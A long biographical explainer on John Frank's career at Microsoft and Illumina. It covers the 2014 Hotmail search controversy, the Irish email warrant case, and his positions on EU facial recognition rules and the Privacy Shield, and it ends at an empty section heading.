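# John Frank, Microsoft's first Vice President for UN Affairs: career and public positions

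## Who is John Frank, and does he still represent Microsoft at the UN?

John Frank is an American lawyer who worked for Microsoft from 1994 to 2022 and became its first Vice President for UN Affairs on 1 March 2020. He no longer represents Microsoft at the United Nations. He left in spring 2022 for Illumina, a Californian DNA-sequencing technology company, where he started on 18 April. He has very probably left Illumina too, although no reliable source gives a date. Someone doing a quick search could confuse him with Frank X. Shaw, Microsoft's communications chief.

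Frank spent much of his career in government affairs, the part of a company that deals with lawmakers, regulators and international bodies. He came to the field as a lawyer and held legal job titles for his first two decades at Microsoft.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Associate, Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe (law firm) |
| 1988–1994 | Associate, Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom (law firm), San Francisco |
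| 1994–1996 | Attorney, Microsoft Europe, Paris |
| 1996–2002 | Associate General Counsel for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Microsoft, Paris |
| 2002–2015 | Vice President, Deputy General Counsel and chief of staff, Microsoft, Redmond |
| November 2015–February 2020 | Vice President for EU Government Affairs, Microsoft, Brussels |
| March 2020–April 2022 | Vice President for UN Affairs, Microsoft, New York |
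| From 18 April 2022 | Chief Public Affairs Officer, Illumina (end date unconfirmed) |

The United Nations' undated biography, *John Frank*, says he took up the UN post "as of March 1" but gives no year. The year must be 2020, because Microsoft announced its UN office in January 2020, and Microsoft's author page, *John Frank*, includes a post of 6 November 2019, written with his colleague Lani Cossette, that still gives his EU title.

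That joint byline is an exception. Elsewhere, Microsoft now prints "Vice President for UN Affairs" beside posts under his name from as far back as April 2014, when he was a lawyer in Redmond and the company had no UN office. The title therefore doesn't show when he wrote a post or in what capacity. For instance, he wrote a September 2019 article on facial recognition as head of Microsoft's EU government affairs team, regardless of the title the page now shows.

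### Education and law practice

Frank studied public and international affairs at Princeton, in what was then the Woodrow Wilson School, and law at Columbia. He graduated from Princeton in 1981 and from Columbia Law School in 1985, according to *John Frank*, a profile by the technology research firm Constellation Research.

He then spent nine years in private practice. The biographies from his Microsoft years name only Skadden, where he worked in San Francisco. A fuller job history, beginning with two years at Orrick, appeared in January 2017 in Cultural Property Observer's *CPACKed Again on the Way Out the Door*, a blog post about a government committee he was joining. The biography in the White House's *President Biden Announces Key Appointments to Boards and Commissions* (2023) also includes Orrick, so that job is not in doubt, but the blog post is the only source for the exact years at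 each firm. None of these accounts makes clear what kind of law he practised at either firm.

### Paris, 1994–2002

Frank joined Microsoft at its European headquarters in Paris in September 1994. His first task was the legal and regulatory side of launching the Microsoft Network, the online service that later became MSN. The fullest account of this period, *John Frank*, a profile by the American-German Institute (AGI) in Washington, gives no detail of the launch work. But an online service would have raised questions about privacy and consumer protection that boxed software seldom did. Both subjects recur in his later jobs.

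In 1996 he took over the legal and corporate affairs group for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which he led for six years. AGI lists the group's subjects as privacy, security, consumer protection and antitrust. The United Nations biography adds software licensing, copyright and internet regulatory policy, and says the antitrust work involved dealing with the European Commission and national governments.

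During these years he also started Microsoft's European government affairs programme, which argued the company's case on software and online policy. This differed from the legal work he had trained for, because government affairs staff try to influence future rules, while a company's lawyers mostly work out what existing rules require of it. The only source for the claim that Frank started the programme is his professional biography, which he or Microsoft presumably supplied, and AGI gives no year for it. Nothing contradicts the claim, and the EU post he took in 2015 put him in charge of the same kind of work.

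Two disputes give an idea of the competition matters that Microsoft faced in Europe at the time:

- In November 1997 the European Commission closed its file on a quarrel between Microsoft and Santa Cruz Operation, a maker of the UNIX operating system, over a contract from 1987. By the account of Microsoft (1997), the outcome upheld its right to royalties if Santa Cruz Operation used Microsoft's code in its UNIX products.
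- The second dispute was more dangerous. Sun Microsystems, a competitor in server software, complained that in October 1998 Microsoft had refused to disclose interface information, the technical details that other companies need if their servers are to work properly with Windows computers. As the European Commission (2000) set out in August 2000, Sun saw the launch of Windows 2000 as the last step in a plan to drive all serious competitors out of the server software market. Sun also accused Microsoft of sorting rivals into friends and enemies when it licensed the information. The Commission had received evidence that Microsoft was not disclosing enough.

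It is unknown how much of either case Frank handled himself. His biographies mention competition work in general but no specific case. When Microsoft welcomed the 1997 decision, it quoted Brad Smith, then its associate general counsel for international matters and later Frank's superior in Redmond.

Press quotations from Frank are missing for his Paris period. The only dated record of him from those years is a notice for RPI Europe's *Hertford Seminar in Regulation*, dated 7 December 2001. It gives his title as Associate General Counsel for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and lists him as the speaker on "US v Microsoft and its implications for competition policy", a talk about the American antitrust case against his employer. So by the end of his time in Paris he was defending or at least explaining the company to an audience interested in regulation, but the notice does not include his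 argument. His views on antitrust and privacy in the 1990s remain unknown.

### Redmond, Brussels and New York

In 2002 Frank moved to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, as chief of staff to Smith and as Deputy General Counsel, a rank just below the head of the legal department. In that job he had to answer in 2014 for the company's search of a customer's Hotmail account. From November 2015 he led the EU government affairs teams in Brussels and the national capitals, where he argued for Microsoft's positions on cloud computing, privacy and, increasingly, AI. From March 2020 he built up the UN Affairs office to represent Microsoft at the United Nations, with a team in New York, Geneva and Seattle. He again reported to Smith, by then the company's president.

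Nearly everything Frank wrote or signed during his UN years uses the term "multi-stakeholder", which means that companies and civil society groups take part alongside governments in making or carrying out rules. The UN Foundation's *John Frank* describes his team's purpose as advancing "multistakeholder solutions", and his biography from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum on internet policy, has "multi-stakeholder action" in the same place. The term is less neutral than it sounds, because the UN is an organisation of states in which a company has no vote, and anyone who asks for a multi-stakeholder process is asking the states to make room for others. A company's representative who asks for this is also asking on his employer's behalf.

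### The move to Illumina

Illumina (2022) announced Frank's appointment on 11 April 2022, a week before he started. As Chief Public Affairs Officer, he oversaw government affairs and public policy worldwide, as well as the company's social responsibility work, patient advocacy, and privacy and ethics office. He reported to the chief executive, Francis deSouza, and advised the executive team and the board on how politics and regulation might affect the business.

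Illumina wanted to bring its various advocacy efforts under one person, and deSouza linked the appointment to widening patients' access to genomics, the reading and medical use of people's DNA. Frank had no earlier health care job on his record, but deSouza praised his experience with governments. Frank had also run privacy compliance teams in Redmond, so the privacy office's work was familiar to him.

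It is hard to establish whether he still works there, because several outdated web pages describe him in the present tense. The most likely to mislead is CNAS's *John Frank*, an undated profile by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It gives his Illumina title at the top and lists him as a member of the think tank's biotechnology task force. CNAS (2022) announced the task force's members on 9 November 2022, so the profile probably dates from about then and doesn't show where he worked in later years.

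The last official statement that Frank held the job is from 14 April 2023, when the White House described him as Illumina's Senior Vice President and Chief Public Affairs Officer. Records of his share dealings continue for another three weeks. American securities law requires a listed company's senior officers to report trades in its shares. *John Edward Frank*, a page on CapEdge, an investor site that collects these reports, shows that Illumina granted him stock on 1 March 2023. On 5 May he gave up 104 shares, worth about $20,760, as a payment connected with a stock award, which left him with 9,166. As of April 2024, CapEdge listed nothing later. This is slight evidence that he was no longer a senior officer by March 2024, since he would probably have received another grant that spring, but he could also have stayed on in a role that did not require such reports.

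*John Frank*, an entry on a second investor site, Zonebourse, lists 1 August 2023 as the end of his time at Illumina and shows no current post. But it gives the job he left as general counsel, a post he never held at Illumina, so the date may also be wrong.

In June 2026 Illumina's list of executives included neither Frank nor his old post of chief public affairs officer, and government affairs had passed to the Chief Legal Officer, Scott Davies. In July Illumina announced that a new Chief Legal Officer, Julie Coletti, would lead the government affairs teams, and in November 2026 it still showed the same arrangement. DeSouza has also left, and the chief executive is now Jacob Thaysen, who joined the company in 2023. Illumina's pages do not show when Frank left. He most likely did so some time after May 2023, and August of that year is plausible but unconfirmed. No reliable source shows what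 he has done since.

### Public appointments and boards

Outside his jobs, Frank had a seat from 2016 to 2019 on the Committee for the Preservation of the White House, and President Biden reappointed him in April 2023. The committee advises on the building's state rooms and its collections of art and furniture. Frank collects French decorative arts and has a special interest in the furniture maker Pierre-Antoine Bellangé. He also chaired the board of the Seattle Art Museum from 2013 to 2015.

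His other presidential appointment drew some criticism. The White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts*, dated 11 January 2017, nine days before Obama left office, lists Frank among the people the president intended to appoint to the Cultural Property Advisory Committee. The eleven-member committee advises on whether the United States should restrict imports of other countries' antiquities. Cultural Property Observer, a blog that advocates for collectors and dealers, objected that Obama was filling every seat on his way out and had chosen nobody to represent the trade in antiquities and coins. The blog listed Frank, with a question mark, as the holder of a seat meant for the trade. Citing ABC News, it also described him as a "bundler", someone who gathers campaign donations from others, in the category above $500,000. Later biographies confirm that he received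 the appointment but don't give the length of his service.

By 2023 he also had two memberships closer to his work. He was a life member of the Council on Foreign Relations, the New York foreign policy institute, and sat on the board of the US Council for International Business, which represents American companies in international bodies, including the UN. The Internet Governance Forum's biography shows that he already held the board seat while he ran Microsoft's UN office. Little is certain about his life after Illumina, including whether he still holds either position or his place on the White House committee.

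## What did he do as a senior lawyer at Microsoft's headquarters?

As Deputy General Counsel and Brad Smith's chief of staff from 2002 to 2015, Frank ran several teams in Microsoft's legal department. His biography at American University's Washington College of Law lists teams for law enforcement and national security, industry affairs, corporate law, competition law and privacy compliance, as well as the department's own technology and business operations. His work with the law enforcement team, which handled official demands for customers' data, brought him into public view.

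That happened in 2013, the year Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about government surveillance of the internet. An index of Microsoft's policy blog lists a post by Frank, dated 14 June 2013, about the law enforcement and national security requests the company received in the second half of 2012. In September he announced that Microsoft had amended its petition to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees American intelligence surveillance. The company wanted permission to publish more about the secret orders it received. By the time the Hotmail case became public, Frank was already speaking publicly for Microsoft, which wanted governments to be more open about reading people's email.

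### The search of a blogger's Hotmail account

In September 2012 Microsoft's security team heard from a tipster that an anonymous French blogger had code from the system that activates Windows. The blogger had written to the tipster from a Hotmail address, and Microsoft owned Hotmail. Nakashima (2014), in *Microsoft says it snooped on Hotmail to track leak*, set out what followed, drawing on the FBI's complaint:

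- Microsoft confirmed that the code was its own trade secret. On 7 September 2012 its Office of Legal Compliance approved "content pulls" from the blogger's account.
- Investigators found messages to the blogger from Alex Kibkalo, a Russian software architect who worked for Microsoft in Lebanon. The messages contained fixes for Windows 8 RT that the company had not yet released. Investigators also went through instant messages between the two men and files in Kibkalo's cloud storage.
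- In July 2013, some ten months after approving the search, Microsoft gave the FBI the results of its investigation.
- The FBI's complaint, filed in Seattle on 17 March 2014, made the search public.

Kibkalo pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets. According to SecurityWeek's *Former Microsoft Worker Sent to Prison for Theft of Trade Secrets*, he received three months in prison and agreed to pay Microsoft $22,500. When the news first came out, nobody had accused the blogger of a crime.

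The search was probably legal. eWeek's *Privacy Concerns Dog Microsoft After Arrest of Windows Leaker* (2014), citing The New York Times, explained that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets a provider read and disclose customers' messages when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Hotmail's terms of service gave Microsoft much the same right.

Frank responded for the company on 20 March. The statement carried his byline and his title at the time when Dissent (2014) reposted it the next day in *Microsoft clarifies/revises procedures for searching Hotmail accounts*. In the full version, Microsoft's *Strengthening our policies for investigations*, he wrote that Hotmail should be private but that this case was exceptional. He said the company had evidence that the blogger had sold stolen Microsoft property before and meant to do so again. He added that the terms of service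 allowed the search and that a legal team separate from the investigators had first reviewed the evidence. He also explained why Microsoft had not gone to a judge: "Courts do not, however, issue orders authorizing someone to search themselves".

He then made four commitments for future cases:

1. Microsoft would search a customer's email or other services only if the circumstances would justify a court order, supposing one were available.
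2. A legal team separate from the investigators would assess the evidence. If it found enough for a court order, an outside attorney who was a former federal judge would have to agree before the search went ahead.
3. Lawyers would supervise the search and keep it to the matter under investigation.
4. Microsoft would publish the number of such searches, and of the accounts affected, in its twice-yearly transparency report.

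Much of this was existing practice. Frank said the separate legal review had already taken place in 2012 and had applied a standard "comparable" to a court's. The former judge and the published counts were new. The search of the blogger's account would probably still have gone ahead under the new rules, with the former judge's approval as an added step.

A shorter, apparently earlier version of the statement was less apologetic. ITPro's *Microsoft reacts to Outlook.com search fears* quoted it as calling the company's actions "appropriate given the specific circumstances". The full version claimed only that the actions were within company policy and the law, and it acknowledged people's concerns.

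### Who checks a company that judges its own search?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014), an American digital rights group, called Frank's point about courts a false premise because Microsoft had searched a customer's email stored on its servers, not "itself". EFF argued that if Microsoft's lawyers thought they had probable cause, they could have taken the tip to the FBI, which could have asked a judge for a warrant. Instead, EFF said, Microsoft had set up an "internal corporate shadow court".

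EFF's argument is stronger. Frank was right that a company doesn't get a warrant to look at its own servers, but that doesn't mean no judge could have been involved. He wrote in his own statement that Microsoft had worked with law enforcement agencies in several countries and that a court had ordered the search of a home in the same investigation, so the company was already in touch with authorities who could go to a judge.

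His safeguards also left Microsoft in too many roles. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the holder of the evidence, and it would have decided whether that evidence justified a search. The only outsider, the former judge, would have been working for Microsoft. Frank did not promise to tell customers about a search, so they would have had no chance to object. The published totals would have shown how often Microsoft searched accounts but not whether it had good reason to. The law, however, required none of these steps.

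EFF also objected to the terms of service on which Frank relied. The terms let Microsoft look inside a customer's account to enforce its user agreement, which included a code of conduct so broad that a customer could break it by emailing a link to a page with nudity, even in a cartoon. EFF did not think Microsoft was searching accounts on such grounds, but the terms would have allowed it. EDRi, a Brussels-based association of European digital rights groups, similarly complained in its *ENDitorial* (2014) that the terms were too vague for anyone to predict how Microsoft would use them.

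Other critics thought the search was bad for business. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, called it "stupid" and asked what blogger would use the service now. The timing was also poor, because Microsoft was running its "Scroogled" advertising campaign, which attacked Google for scanning customers' email to sell advertisements.

Frank's rules lasted eight days. On 28 March Smith announced that if Microsoft suspected someone of using its services to traffic in property stolen from the company, it would "not inspect a customer's private content" itself. It would refer the matter to law enforcement, as EFF had proposed. In the passages quoted in Techdirt's *Kudos*, Smith maintained that the search had been lawful but conceded that a company that wanted governments to rely on formal legal process should do the same in its own investigations. It is unknown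 whether Frank argued for or against the change.

Smith also promised to write the rule into the customer terms, which would make it "binding on Microsoft" (Dissent, 2014, *We’re listening*). Microsoft apparently added it to the privacy statement for Outlook.com and OneDrive that June, according to a personal blog quoting The Seattle Times (AKSARBENT, 2014, *Microsoft's new Terms of Service*).

The new rule covered only suspected theft from Microsoft, but Techdirt wanted a promise that nobody would see any customer's content without a judge's warrant. In *Reforming Terms of Service* (2014), EFF agreed to join a project on best practices that Microsoft had proposed, but argued that companies should not reserve broad rights over customers' content, even if they rarely use those rights.

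### The emails in Ireland

Meanwhile, Frank's law enforcement team was handling a case in which Microsoft was instead defending a customer's privacy. On 4 December 2013 James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for a customer's email account. Microsoft handed over what it held in the United States, such as the addresses and times of messages. It refused to produce the messages themselves, which were on a server in Dublin, and asked the court to quash that part of the warrant.

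It argued that an American warrant does not allow agents to search a house in Dublin, so it should not allow them to obtain a customer's emails stored there either. If prosecutors wanted the emails, it said, they should ask Ireland for them under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, which sets out how each obtains evidence from the other.

Francis (2014) rejected this on 25 April. *US judge orders Microsoft to hand over user information held in Ireland*, a summary by the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall, gives his reasons. He saw a warrant for email as a hybrid that is executed like a subpoena (an order to hand something over), because it goes to the provider and no agent enters the building where the servers are. Microsoft stored messages near the country that a customer had entered at registration, and he worried that a criminal could put email out of reach by entering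 a foreign one. He also worried that requests under treaties would slow investigations.

In the Irish case, Microsoft insisted on the customer's rights in the mail. This was awkward because, five weeks earlier, Frank had defended the Hotmail search by treating a customer's mail as something that Microsoft could search as its own. Smith wrote in The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Microsoft reproduced, that the outcome of the Irish case could depend on whether an email belongs to the customer or to the provider. The two positions are legally compatible, because the rules for a provider protecting its property differ from those for a government with a warrant. But Smith's change of policy in March had made the company's position in the Irish case much easier to defend.

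Frank probably did not write Microsoft's response to the April ruling, "One step on the path to challenging search warrant jurisdiction", although Microsoft's author page now lists it under his name. Both the Canadian summary and *U.S. Court Rules Microsoft Must Release User Data Stored Overseas*, by the American law firm Hunton, credit the post to David Howard, another Deputy General Counsel. Both covered the ruling as news, so they are better evidence than the author page, which also gives Frank a title he received six years later. The post's comparison with searching a home abroad, quoted at length in Engadget's *Judge rules US search warrants still apply to info stored overseas* (2014), was Microsoft's argument, most likely in Howard's words.

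Microsoft lost again before a district judge in July 2014, and the court held it in contempt for refusing to comply. It appealed, with a good deal of support. Microsoft's *About the case* lists twelve briefs from outsiders, including Apple, Amazon, Verizon, a group of large news organisations and the Irish government. Not every privacy specialist was convinced. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Whose Laws Control Your Data* (2014) warned against jumping "on the Microsoft bandwagon", because it was far from clear that the company's approach was best for users or the law.

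On 14 July 2016, three appeal judges ruled unanimously for Microsoft. Their order, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Foreign Data Search Warrants* (2016), lifted the contempt finding and quashed the part of the warrant that covered content stored abroad.

Frank gave his own account of the case in Microsoft's *Our search warrant case* on 5 September 2016, when he was already working in Brussels. He wrote that he led the law enforcement compliance work in Redmond when Microsoft brought the case, and that "we" brought it with colleagues and outside law firms. He presented the ruling as a victory for European customers, who wanted European privacy law to protect their data. He also acknowledged that it helped Microsoft commercially, because the company was building data centres in Europe and the ruling eased a worry that put customers off cloud services. He wanted governments to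 settle the matter through international agreements, and he hoped Europeans would give American courts their views if the case went further.

The Supreme Court agreed in October 2017 to hear the government's appeal. ABA Journal reported that the government argued the law concerned what a provider did inside the United States. Microsoft's American staff could retrieve the emails from Dublin and hand them over in the United States, so in the government's view it was not applying American law abroad.

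In March 2018, a few weeks after the justices heard the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which requires American providers to produce data under their control wherever they store it. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and on 17 April the Supreme Court set aside the 2016 ruling and declared the case moot without deciding the point.

The government got what it wanted on the central question, and the protection Frank had celebrated lasted less than two years. But the Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries on direct access to data held by each other's companies, and gives providers some grounds to object when an order conflicts with foreign law. Microsoft had supported the bill, and Frank had called for new international agreements in March 2015. The outcome therefore partly achieved the policy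 he had argued for, even though it was a defeat for the company's reading of the old law.

### Transparency reports and the Transparency Hub

He made that call in Microsoft's *When transparency alone isn’t enough*, which introduced the company's figures on government requests for the second half of 2014. Access to data should follow the rule of law, he wrote, and governments should not demand back doors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let them get around a product's security. He asked for three things:

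- reform of American surveillance law, including the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the same statute that had permitted the Hotmail search
- clearer international rules on police access to data abroad, for which he thought the LEADS Act, a bill then before Congress, was a step in the right direction
- a commitment by governments not to hack technology companies to get data outside the legal process.

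On 14 October 2015, shortly before he moved to Brussels, Frank announced the Transparency Hub, a website that brought Microsoft's reports together. Microsoft's *New Transparency Hub debuts with latest reports* gives these figures for law enforcement requests:

| | July–December 2014 | January–June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 31,002 | 35,228 |
| Requests rejected for not meeting legal requirements | 2,342 | 4,383 |

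Frank called the growth in requests "slight". Requests rose nearly 14% in six months, but only about 2% from the first half of 2014, when his figures from March imply there were 34,494. In early 2015, 3% of requests led Microsoft to disclose the content of messages or files, which he said it never did without a court order or warrant.

The new part of the Hub was a report on requests to remove content, most of them for links in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It covered demands from governments, claims by copyright owners and requests from Europeans under the "right to be forgotten", which a 2014 European court ruling had established. Microsoft required such requests in writing and told users when it had removed results. It removed links worldwide in copyright cases, but otherwise only from the Bing versions for the countries concerned. Frank described the report as "very much a V1" and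 promised more detail later.

*Microsoft Corp*, an assessment by Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies, placed Microsoft third overall with 56% but gave it less than half the available points on freedom of expression. The Hub opened two weeks too late to be included, but the group thought several of the Hub's disclosures were relevant to that category.

In March 2014, Frank promised to report how many times Microsoft had searched customers' accounts for its own investigations, but neither of his 2015 posts mentions the number. There may have been no searches to report because of Smith's rule.

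## What rules did he want for AI and personal data in Europe?

Frank wanted a binding EU law on facial recognition that would make developers disclose the technology's limits, let outsiders test it and keep people in charge of serious decisions. He did not want a general ban. On personal data, he wanted companies to be able to keep sending it across the Atlantic under rules that satisfied European privacy law. He also wanted police to follow agreed procedures when seeking evidence from another country. He took these positions between November 2015 and February 2020, when he led Microsoft's EU government affairs teams.

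He came to AI fairly late in that job. His earliest post on the subject appears to be "AI and us: time to frame the conversation", which Microsoft dates to 26 September 2018.

### The case for a law on facial recognition

A year later he made his fullest argument in an article for the German news site FOCUS Online. The English version is Microsoft's *The stakes are too high to let facial recognition regulation slide*, dated 9 September 2019. Ursula von der Leyen was about to become President of the European Commission and had promised AI legislation within her first hundred days, so the timing was good for anyone who wanted to shape it. His argument had four steps:

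1. AI is useful, and people seldom question it because it makes their lives easier. But it also raises serious questions about fundamental rights, above all in facial recognition, which activists warned could serve mass surveillance and censorship.
2. High-level ethical principles can guide companies, but "they aren't enough".
3. The technology is still in its infancy, which is a reason to set standards early. Without a legal minimum there would be a "race to the bottom".
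4. By the time the first dystopian uses appear, it will be too late to prevent them. Europe therefore needs binding regulation now.

The third step involves Microsoft's commercial interest. A company that turns down a risky sale can lose the money to a less careful competitor, unless the law restrains both. At a Microsoft event in Dublin, apparently in 2019, Frank gave the example of an American police department that wanted to connect Microsoft's facial recognition service to its officers' body cameras and identify people on the spot. According to TahawulTech's *Microsoft executives discuss AI and cybersecurity at Digital Summit*, he said the technology wasn't good enough for this because it would produce false matches "in a racially disparate way". He added that the police accepted this once Microsoft explained it.

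TechHQ's *Microsoft, Google clash on proposed EU facial recognition ban* reported that Microsoft turned down a Californian request, probably this one. It also reported that Microsoft had sold its facial recognition technology to at least one American prison, so the company accepted some law enforcement customers and refused others.

In the September article Frank asked for three things:

- Developers should have to disclose what their facial recognition services can and cannot do.
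- Independent outsiders should test the services for accuracy and bias, so that buyers know whether to trust them.
- If the technology ever becomes reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, a human should review them, and there should be documentation of the data behind the system. His examples were policing, criminal sentencing, parole, jobs, education and mortgages.

He based these demands on research that had found higher error rates for women and racial minorities. He thought developers could reduce the errors with better training data, but outsiders could not check how well a service performed. In Dublin he had complained that providers were not making the necessary disclosures or letting third parties run tests.

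All three demands are mainly about mistakes. They would do little about surveillance, because a more accurate system is also better at following people around a city. Frank called that threat serious and wrote that politicians must consider "how, where and whether" to use the technology. He was firm that Europe needed a law, but he did not name any use it should forbid, which is the most difficult part to decide.

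The demands also followed company policy. Smith had already called for transparency and third-party testing, as BetaNews' *Microsoft says it is time for government regulation of facial recognition* reported. Smith also wanted shops and other businesses to put up conspicuous notices, with customers who then came in counting as having consented. Frank left this rule out, perhaps because he thought it unnecessary or unwise in Europe, where data protection law already covered biometric data such as face scans. He described that law as the foundation for any new rules.

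### Ethics or law?

Frank had addressed the responsibilities of AI companies earlier that year, at a conference in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019. Finland organised it with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which then had 47 member states. He gave the opening address for an exhibition of AI work by companies, researchers and public bodies. The Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019) summarises the speech in one sentence, as a call for attention to the responsibilities of private companies and their efforts to meet them. He also recorded a short video on what human rights regulation of AI should be based on.

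Speakers at the conference who mentioned ethical guidelines were highly sceptical of them as a replacement for law. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called codes of ethics "an important complement to, but not a substitute for" binding human rights commitments. Frank took much the same view in September, but it is unclear whether he already held it in Helsinki.

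In May 2019 the 47 governments agreed to start work on a legal framework for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs*. The result was a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024.

### Why he opposed a general ban

In January 2020 Frank discussed facial recognition on *Brussels Bytes*, a podcast of the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank. By Microsoft's account, he said that the risks of bias and mass surveillance should not lead Europe to ban facial recognition entirely, and that lawmakers should consider each use separately. He also said that society would not accept technology "that doesn't reflect our social values".

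Frank's remarks came just before a public argument about banning facial recognition in public spaces. The podcast, *The European society at a technological juncture with John Frank, Microsoft* (Lilkov, 2020), was published on 15 January. The next evening, *EU considers temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (Delcker and Smith-Meyer, 2020) revealed a draft Commission white paper that raised the possibility of a ban of up to five years. Frank was therefore not responding to that report, although he may have known what the Commission was considering.

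The draft's facial recognition ban would have applied only in public spaces, with possible exceptions for security projects and for research and development, according to Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology*. The draft also set out five options for regulating AI in general, Stolton (2020) reported in *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'*.

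Smith then openly opposed the ban. ITPro's *Microsoft disagrees with EU facial-recognition ban* quotes him as wanting to tackle the problems "with a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver", by forbidding particular harmful uses. He mentioned charities that use facial recognition to find missing children, and said the only way to improve a technology is to use it. Sundar Pichai, Google's head, was more open to a waiting period.

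What Frank had written gives some support to the temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces that Microsoft opposed. The Commission's draft proposed the pause because regulators still needed a "sound methodology" for assessing the technology's effects. Four months earlier, Frank had written that there was no way to check how facial recognition services performed and that prevention was better than cure. If both points are right, there is good reason to keep the technology out of public spaces until proper tests exist. Smith's view that developers improve the technology by using it is an argument against a ban, but the people in those spaces would be harmed by its errors.

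The best argument on Microsoft's side was that a ban would also stop good uses. One of Frank's examples was Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes the surroundings to people with impaired vision. A broadly worded ban might have restricted it in the street, where it is most useful. His favourite example, logging in to a laptop or phone with one's face, doesn't support the argument, because the draft ban was about public spaces.

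The Commission dropped the temporary ban from the white paper it published in February 2020, as infolaw's *Divergence from EU* noted. It is unknown whether Microsoft's objections contributed to this. Microsoft formally replied in June, after Frank had left Brussels. Its *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (2020) said that building trust in AI "might require new laws" in some cases. This was much milder than Frank's demand for binding rules on facial recognition, though it concerned AI as a whole.

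### Did Microsoft oppose stricter rules elsewhere?

Critics in Microsoft's home state thought the company asked for regulation so that it could get a weak version. In early 2019, legislators in Washington State were considering two approaches, which Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* compared:

| | Bill Microsoft opposed | Bill Microsoft supported |
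|---|---|---|
| Origin | The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drafted it | Part of a wider data protection bill similar to EU law |
| Government use | Banned until it met certain conditions, including a report by the state attorney general showing equal accuracy across skin colours, genders and ages | Allowed, but with no ongoing surveillance of individuals in public without a court order or an emergency |

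Shankar Narayan of the ACLU's Washington branch said the bill Microsoft supported would lead to a world where face surveillance was "ubiquitous and the norm". The ACLU expected the authorities to use the emergency exception as a loophole. A Microsoft lawyer replied at a committee hearing that the ACLU's bill would block beneficial government uses, and an association of sheriffs and police chiefs agreed. GeekWire reported that Microsoft said it wanted regulators to get ahead of AI instead of catching up later.

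The critics were right that Microsoft opposed the stricter bill, but the company's position was coherent, because the bill it preferred contained real limits on surveillance. Both sides also wanted proof that facial recognition worked equally well for everyone. The ACLU wanted to keep government agencies from using it until that proof existed, while Microsoft wanted to let them start before then. Frank's September article likewise asked for independent tests without saying that anyone should have to wait for the results.

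The data protection bill passed the state Senate in 2019 but died in the House. In spring 2020 Washington adopted a separate facial recognition law that Microsoft had lobbied for, according to The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020). Smith praised it as a breakthrough. The technology site Input, citing OneZero, objected that a Microsoft employee had written it. There is no sign that Frank worked on any of these bills from Brussels.

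### What EU law now says about facial recognition

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans particular uses of AI and sets conditions on others. The Act is closer to what Microsoft wanted than to a general ban, although its bans are more specific than anything Frank proposed.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Each use normally needs advance approval from a court or an independent authority, and national law must allow it. The exception for missing people covers the example Smith gave in 2020. The Act also bans companies and governments from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

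Most other systems that identify people at a distance count as "high-risk", including those that police use to search recorded footage, but face unlock on a phone does not. The duties for high-risk systems resemble Frank's 2019 demands. Developers must tell buyers how accurate a system is and when it may fail, and people must be able to oversee it. The duties match his demand for independent testing least closely, because a developer that follows recognised European standards may assess its own facial recognition system.

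These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, The National Law Review reported that month. The new date is more than eight years after Frank wrote that Europe needed binding rules immediately.

### The Privacy Shield

When Frank arrived in Brussels, the urgent problem was the transfer of personal data to the United States. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice had struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement thousands of companies used for these transfers, because American surveillance left Europeans' data without adequate protection. The Commission and the US government then negotiated a replacement, the Privacy Shield.

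Frank supported the EU-US Privacy Shield early. In a post of 11 April 2016, Microsoft (2016) announced that the company would join, answer individual complaints within 45 days and follow the advice of European data protection authorities in disputes. Frank wanted the deal approved "as negotiated", but warned that no single agreement could settle every privacy question for good. Fortune (2016) reported the same day that, according to leaks, the authorities would not endorse it.

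Frank was more confident by July, when the Commission was about to adopt the final version. He wrote in Microsoft's *EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* that Safe Harbor had fallen short of European requirements and that the new deal met each of them. He said it gave Europeans a right to legal redress and put data transfers on a "solid legal foundation". He also said public debate had led to important improvements since the spring, which suggests that critics had been right not to accept the deal he wanted approved in April.

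The Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield too, on 16 July 2020, when Frank was already at the UN office. It found that American surveillance programmes still went further than strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. The new ombudsperson, who was meant to handle their complaints, was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies. Frank had therefore been wrong about legal redress, which he had called one of the deal's main strengths. His warning in April that further steps would be necessary was better founded.

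The EU and the United States announced another replacement in March 2022. In *EU-U.S. data agreement an important milestone for data protection* (2022), Microsoft promised to challenge any American data demand that did not comply with the agreement. The Commission adopted the new framework in July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

### Police access to electronic evidence

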